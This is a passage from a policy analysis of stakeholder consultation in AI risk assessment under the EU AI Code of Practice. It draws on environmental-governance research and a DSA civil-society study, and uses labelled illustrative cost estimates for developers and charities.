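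Agencies did not choose their methods at random. An agency that cares about a river may invite more people to discuss it and also write a stricter plan, but it might have written the same plan without consulting anyone. In *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, Jager, Challies and colleagues (2019) first found high correlations between participation and environmental results, but most of these largely disappeared once they accounted for the agency's own goals.

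The team's full 2023 meta-analysis of 305 cases is more favourable to participation. Even after the researchers controlled for the agency's goals, decisions were stronger when participants communicated intensively, when they could shape the decision, and when the process represented different groups. The power to shape the decision was the most stable predictor. Intensive communication predicted stronger protection of nature but not of environmental health.

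Rose and colleagues note that consultation involves essentially no transfer of power. These findings therefore support giving outsiders a share in the decision more than they support collecting their views and then deciding without them.

Statistical controls also can't replace random assignment, because researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. The same doubt applies to AI. Concern about users in distress may lead a developer both to hire clinicians and to add safety tests, so an outsider who sees both can't tell how much the clinicians contributed.

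The database measures how well a decision protects the environment, not how well it matches the size of the risk. Participants' own attitudes to the environment strongly predicted the result. A developer that consults only campaigners for stricter AI rules will probably hear demands for stricter safeguards, and these may reflect its choice of participants as much as the danger.

The time scale of the problem also matters. Rose and colleagues compared 131 decisions about longer-term problems, such as nuclear waste, with 172 about shorter-term ones. For long-term problems, decisions were stronger after careful discussion on equal terms, while the representation of environmental and economic interests made no difference. For short-term problems, decisions were stronger when those interests were represented, and discussion made no difference. A gradual harm such as growing dependence on chatbots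 may resemble the long-term cases, which would be a reason to let participants talk at length. But 95% of the decisions in the database were regional or more local, so the findings may not apply to an AI model that can reach every country at once.

Neither body of research covers trust in much depth. Beierle and Cayford, who used the same 239 cases, treat trust in institutions and the quality of decisions as separate goals of participation. Rose and colleagues measured trust in government before each process began, as a condition that might affect the result, so their analysis can't show whether participation increased trust.

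### How consultation can make an assessment worse

Well-organised groups can dominate a consultation. Jager and colleagues found that conservation results were worse when consultation processes included more representatives of people who wanted to exploit a natural resource. For the phone feature, the equivalent might be companies that already plan to sell automated calling services. They can send staff to every meeting, while the abuse helpline may have nobody to send.

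A developer can limit this by asking each group separately before any joint meeting and by recording who funds each one. It should also count sources of knowledge instead of submissions, because ten letters from members of one trade association may contain only one independent observation, as in the earlier calculation. It should still consult the companies, which may know better than anyone how many calls their customers intend to make.

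Vivid or familiar risks can also draw attention away from more severe ones. Suppose 40 people complain that the model's voice is unsettling, and one telephone engineer mentions that thousands of automated calls could block an emergency line. If the developer ranks concerns by how often people raise them, it will put the voice ahead of the emergency line.

Weidinger and colleagues warn that testers with open instructions may drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially if they earn rewards for obvious finds. Research reviewed by Rose and colleagues suggests that people think less about the long term when a problem seems uncertain and remote. But in their own results, uncertainty didn't weaken decisions about long-term problems.

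STAR spread testers' attention fairly evenly by giving each one a specific rule to attack, a type of use and sometimes a group of people to target. Specialists may find such instructions too restrictive, so a developer could treat them as a starting point. The developer should also ask about severity and probability separately, and investigate any plausible report of very severe harm, even if only one person makes it.

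Consultation that comes too late, or that leaves participants nothing to decide, may only ratify a decision. At the Lipari landfill in New Jersey in the early 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency tightly controlled the agenda of public meetings, and residents had little technical help. They contributed little and felt "ignorant and overwhelmed", according to a study that Beierle cites. At Fort Ord in California, the US Army consulted an advisory committee that was not supposed to recommend policies. The clean-ups at both sites remained controversial.

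Consulting people after the decision has been made can make an assessment worse on several of the four measures at once. The developer misses information it could have used, the safeguards stay the same, and readers of the report may still think outsiders checked the work. If participants later learn that the decision had already been made, they may trust the developer less than if it had never consulted them.

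A developer can reduce the danger by consulting while it still has at least two realistic options. It could write down its preferred option beforehand and give it to someone independent, who could later compare it with the final decision. Participants may also need their own expert. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, residents in a dispute over a toxic waste incinerator hired a technical adviser, joined in the analysis and helped find a broader solution.

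### Which links nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have followed the whole path from consultation to less harm from an AI model. Several of the individual links also lack a direct test:

- whether developers that consult affected people find more relevant risks in an advanced model than developers that rely on their own staff and the literature;
- whether adding affected people to a panel of experts makes its probability estimates more accurate;
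- whether consultation leads to safeguards that the developer wouldn't have chosen anyway, and whether those safeguards then reduce harm among users;
- whether people trust an assessment more when they know whom the developer consulted, and whether good assessments gain more trust than poor ones.

OpenAI's work with clinicians comes closest to showing the third link, because the company added safety tests and reported better replies. But the work had no comparison group, and better replies in a test don't show how many people were safer afterwards. Environmental researchers still have a similar problem after decades of work. *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders?* notes that claims about the results of participation are often assumed but rarely proven.

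A developer could test the first link fairly easily. It might consult outsiders about 20 new features in a year and toss a coin for each one to decide whether its risk team reads the consultation notes before drafting the assessment or only after finishing a first draft. Reviewers would count the relevant risks in each first draft without knowing whether the team had read the notes. Every assessment would still take the consultation into account before release. With so few features, the experiment could detect only a large difference, and it couldn't measure the effect on rare disasters, but several developers could pool their results.

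## What does consultation cost, and who bears the cost?

Consultation requires staff time and legal work from developers, and sometimes delays a release. It also takes time from the people consulted, who are often unpaid, and a charity may have to answer the same questions from several developers. A developer can budget for consultation and try to recover the money from its customers, but a helpline with four employees has to use time it would otherwise spend answering calls.

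### What a developer spends

In the Code, Samwald and colleagues say that dealing with systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources", but they don't estimate the cost. An estimate of what the whole AI Act or DSA costs a company would help little unless it separated consultation from testing, security and paperwork. OpenAI offered $1 million in grants in 2023, but the money was for testing methods of public input rather than for consultation about a particular model.

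An example with invented rates shows the rough proportions. A developer plans to let its model pay users' bills, and it consults six organisations, including a debt advice charity and a support group for people with dementia. Each organisation sends two people for eight hours, including preparation, so one round takes 96 hours. At €60 an hour, paying the participants costs €5,760. The developer's own staff have to find the organisations, explain the feature, attend the meetings, check what they heard and reply. If that takes three hours for every hour a participant gives, at €100 an hour, it costs €28,800. Paying the participants would then add a fifth to the staff cost, so the developer would save little by not paying them.

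Consultation delays a release only if other work has to wait for it. Suppose recruiting participants, holding meetings and writing up notes take four weeks. If the developer does this while still training the model, the launch date need not change. If the developer starts when the model is ready for testing, and the tests depend on what participants say, the launch slips by four weeks, and a competitor may release a similar feature in the meantime.

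Confidentiality adds to the cost of consultation. If the developer is consulting people about a secret feature, such as one that pays bills, lawyers have to draft agreements and someone has to supervise demonstrations. If the subject is dangerous, such as a step in making a pathogen, the developer also needs vetted participants and a secure place to meet. The developer also has to protect sensitive information that participants share, such as when a man with dementia describes how he lost his savings.

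Strict confidentiality can also exclude the people a developer most needs to hear from. Under the Code, external evaluators must have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. A debt charity whose volunteers share one email account could hardly meet the same standard. If it signed a confidentiality agreement, it might be unable to warn its clients about a danger it had noticed. The developer can avoid much of this problem by asking about bill-paying software in general, since the information it gathers under Measure 3.1 does not have to be about its own model. It needs an agreement only when it wants people to react to the unreleased model.

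Lawyers may worry most that consultation will leave a written record of a warning the developer did not follow. Suppose the debt charity says at a meeting that the model might pay a credit card bill the day before the rent is due. The developer considers this unlikely and launches the feature, and a tenant loses her home. Her lawyer would want the meeting notes because they show that the developer knew of the danger. A cautious company might therefore take no notes, or avoid consulting anyone.

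Correia de Carvalho and Griffin report a similar suspicion about online platforms in *Who speaks and who is heard?*, their study of civil society's role under the DSA. Some participants felt that platforms had become harder to reach since the law took effect, possibly because the companies feared revealing something a regulator could use against them.

Notes can also protect a developer if they record why it rejected a warning and what it tested before doing so. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't say the same about recording a warning. The AI Office could add that statement to its guidance. The guidance would not bind a court hearing the tenant's claim, but it would remove one reason for keeping poor records.

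### Industry's complaint and civil society's reply

Technology companies complained about the Code's burdens throughout its drafting. In December 2024, the trade association CCIA Europe (2024) warned that the second draft would jeopardise companies' trade secrets. Its senior policy manager, Boniface de Champris, objected to "burdensome external risk assessments" in the third draft (Euronews, 2025). Twelve digital-sector associations found that draft's reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. On the day the final version appeared, CCIA Europe's statement *AI Act* (2025) still described "a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

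These objections are mainly about testing and paperwork and have little to do with the cost of consulting affected people, which the Code leaves optional. The objection about trade secrets does apply to consultation, though a developer can limit what it reveals. Most large developers signed the final Code despite the burden, although the law firm Slaughter and May noted in 2025 that several had said they would not sign the second draft.

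Civil society groups had the opposite worry. In a joint letter about the third draft, which CDT (2025) published, they argued that external assessments would lose some of their value if they covered only the risks that developers had identified themselves. They were objecting to the list of optional risks rather than to optional consultation, but a developer that doesn't identify eviction as a risk also has no particular reason to consult a debt charity.

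Evidence from the DSA suggests that companies seldom do optional consultation well. In Correia de Carvalho and Griffin's study, participants who had followed the first round of platforms' risk assessments generally thought that little of the consultation was meaningful and that the rest was closer to "box-checking". Platforms often sent junior or communications staff to events. Researchers said that companies had asked for their findings but never told them whether the findings were used. At least one organisation had shifted resources from talking to platforms to more confrontational methods such as litigation. Poor consultation can therefore cost a company more than it saves, because a lawsuit is far more expensive than replying to the people it consults.

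Both sides may be right, since external testing can be expensive for developers even if consultation is cheap and companies do it badly.

### What the organisations give up

The DSA Observatory, a research project on the law, published the study in February 2026. Its main source is a one-day workshop in Paris in April 2025 with 14 people, including representatives of digital rights groups and a feminist organisation, researchers, an investigative journalist and a former content moderator who campaigns for moderators' labour rights. They discussed how they try to influence platforms and regulators, and sorted the methods into useful, not useful and unsure. Correia de Carvalho and a colleague also did 21 interviews, three of them with workshop participants.

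The researchers listed 110 candidates for the workshop who work on online hate speech, abuse or harassment, and gave priority to people whom debates about the DSA usually overlook. Such a small and deliberately varied sample can show which obstacles exist but not how common they are. The findings also rest on civil society's own accounts, and a platform or the Commission might describe the same meetings differently.

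Many participants said that lack of money limited what they could do. Most organisations in the field rely on private funders, because public grants are scarce and bureaucratic. These funders influence which subjects an organisation works on. One participant had colleagues who stopped dealing with platforms because they had no results to report to their funders. A developer that never says what it did with a charity's advice may therefore make it harder for the charity to justify taking part again.

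Participants can be short of time and capacity as well as money. One interviewee thought very few organisations could read all the platforms' risk reports and pick out the patterns, which is the kind of detailed work the Commission wants. People who helped develop the AI Code said they had little time to read the documents and prepare contributions before each round of feedback.

Correia de Carvalho and Griffin sort the obstacles into three kinds of injustice, which they adapt from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser:

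- **Distribution** concerns the means to take part, including money, staff, legal knowledge, fluent English and travel to Brussels. An interviewee from a grassroots organisation used a French expression to say that the entry ticket is too expensive.
- **Representation** concerns who gets invited. Regulators and platforms tend to turn to specialist groups they already know. A well-connected researcher recalled an open letter from about 19 Romanian organisations and said she or he had not recognised a single name. Affected communities, content moderators and groups outside Europe are also often absent.
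- **Recognition** concerns whether anyone listens to people once they are in the room. Many participants thought that regulators preferred statistics to accounts of personal experience. One organisation planned to present its work on women's and trans rights partly through children's rights, because it thought only that subject would interest conservatives.

Experiences differed, and several well-connected participants praised the Commission's efforts. But a developer could easily reproduce all three problems by expecting the debt charity to work for free, inviting its director but nobody who has been in debt, and asking for statistics when she describes what happened to one family.

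These conditions also make consultation fatigue more likely, in which people receive so many requests and see so few results that they stop answering or answer carelessly. The study does not measure fatigue, but one participant's comments suggested that taking part could feel like free labour. Some child safety organisations, however, said at a workshop hosted by the Commission in May 2025 that platforms had not consulted them enough, especially about new features such as AI chatbots. If a developer invited a wider range of organisations, it would ask less of the usual ones and hear from some of those it had neglected.

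### Coalitions and their price

Many civil society groups respond to these limits by working together. EDRi, for example, is a network of 58 organisations that promotes its members' research and campaigns. In a coalition, a small feminist group can draw on a digital rights organisation's legal knowledge and contacts in Brussels. Members also learn who is already working on a subject, so they can avoid duplicating work.

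Coalitions also take time. One interviewee complained of "spending way too much of my time in coalition calls" but still found them helpful for learning what others were doing. Another saw the many meetings as perhaps a "necessary evil". Funders expect organisations to join, and some funders have paid for coalitions that duplicate each other's work or take opposing positions.

A coalition can also make its members' views seem more alike than they are. Some participants described pressure to agree on which topics matter, and the organisations with the most money and expertise are in the best position to choose those topics. A developer that consults a coalition saves time, but it may hear one agreed opinion when the members hold several. It could ask the coalition to pass on minority views, or interview a few members separately. Many participants preferred small, temporary coalitions with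 a specific goal, which would suit a consultation about a single feature.

### Seven developers and the same six organisations

Suppose seven developers plan features that pay bills, and each wants to consult the same six organisations four times a year. One developer's four rounds take the organisations 384 hours in total. If all seven developers consult separately, the organisations spend 2,688 hours answering similar questions, while one shared process would take 384. The table uses the same invented rate of €60 an hour.

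| Arrangement | Total hours a year | Hours for each organisation | Cost of paying participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 384 | 64 | €23,040 |
| Seven developers, separately | 2,688 | 448 | €161,280 |
| Seven developers, one shared process | 384 | 64 | €23,040 |
| Shared process plus short sessions with each developer | 720 | 120 | €43,200 |

For each organisation, 448 hours is 56 eight-hour days, or roughly a quarter of one employee's working year. A large charity might manage that. If the dementia group has two part-time staff, it would have to refuse most of the developers and would probably accept the one it already knew.

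Sharing the process saves 2,304 hours. The developers could use those hours to consult 36 more organisations, making 42 in total, and what they learn may be more valuable than the time saved.

But a shared meeting can't deal with everything. One developer's model may need the user's approval before each payment, while another's reports payments afterwards, and the dementia group would have different advice for each. Competitors also won't speak openly in front of one another. A developer whose model has just paid a fake invoice in a test could learn a lot from the debt charity, but would be unlikely to mention the failure in front of six rivals. The developers' lawyers would want to keep launch dates and prices out of the discussion, and under the Code, agreements to share information must comply with EU law.

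The last row of the table shows a compromise in which everyone discusses the common risks together, and then one person from each organisation spends two hours with each developer in every round. This adds 336 hours, but the total is still about 27% of what separate consultation would take.

An industry body could host the shared part. The Code encourages developers to share methods and infrastructure for testing models, and lets them use jointly produced surveys and forecasts to estimate when a model will reach the next risk tier. A shared panel would be a modest extension of these provisions. However, industry bodies have already held joint events for platforms and civil society, and critics found none of the participants' feedback in the platforms' reports, so each developer should still reply to the participants itself. Because developers fund the host, it may prefer undemanding organisations,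 so it shouldn't choose all of them.

### Other ways to reduce the burden

Under the Code's proportionality principle, a developer should match the depth of an assessment, and especially the amount of paperwork, to the risk. This allows a short consultation for a minor change, such as a new colour scheme for the payment screen. But the principle helps less when the developer doesn't know how serious a risk is. The developer may think late rent is minor until the charity explains that some of its clients are one missed payment from eviction. It would be sensible for the developer to make at least one short call before deciding that a risk needs no further consultation.

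The developer can also reuse earlier work that still fits the model's risks. If it has good notes from the charity, it could send them back and ask what has changed. That might take each person one hour instead of eight, cutting a round from 96 hours to 12. Participants should be able to object if their advice no longer fits, and another developer would need their permission to reuse it.

Samwald and colleagues also let small and medium-sized businesses, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, give less detail in their Model Reports where their size requires it. These companies can put one board member, rather than a committee, in charge of oversight, and can ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation and post-market monitoring. That help could include finding affected people to consult.

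The Code's relief for small developers should reduce their paperwork more than their contact with outsiders. A firm with 40 employees can release a model that millions of people use, and a tenant who loses her home because of the model is harmed as much as if the developer were large. The Code offers no comparable relief to small charities, although a charity may have fewer staff than the smallest developer.

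Paying participants would do the most to shift the cost of consultation to developers. Groups that seek money for their work may appear less independent, though the study also found that heavy unpaid involvement can make an organisation look like an insider. A developer can reduce the problem by fixing the fee in advance, paying it regardless of what participants say, and publishing the amount. Better still, several developers could pay into an independently managed fund. In the shared process above, each of the seven developers would contribute about €3,300 a year.

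Correia de Carvalho and Griffin address their recommendations to regulators, but developers could follow several of them. They suggest travel money, introductory material for people who don't specialise in the law, and funding without too much paperwork. Organisations could also help decide how they are compensated, and some might prefer something other than money. The debt charity, for instance, might want the developer's data on how often payments fail.

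Developers could also consult when something important changes instead of at fixed intervals. The Code's timetable for assessments already combines both approaches. If each of the seven developers made two material changes a year and consulted separately about each, the organisations would spend 1,344 hours, half as many as with four fixed rounds. Organisations should also be able to request a round, because important changes can happen outside the model. If landlords began to collect rent weekly, the debt charity would probably hear about missed payments before the developer.
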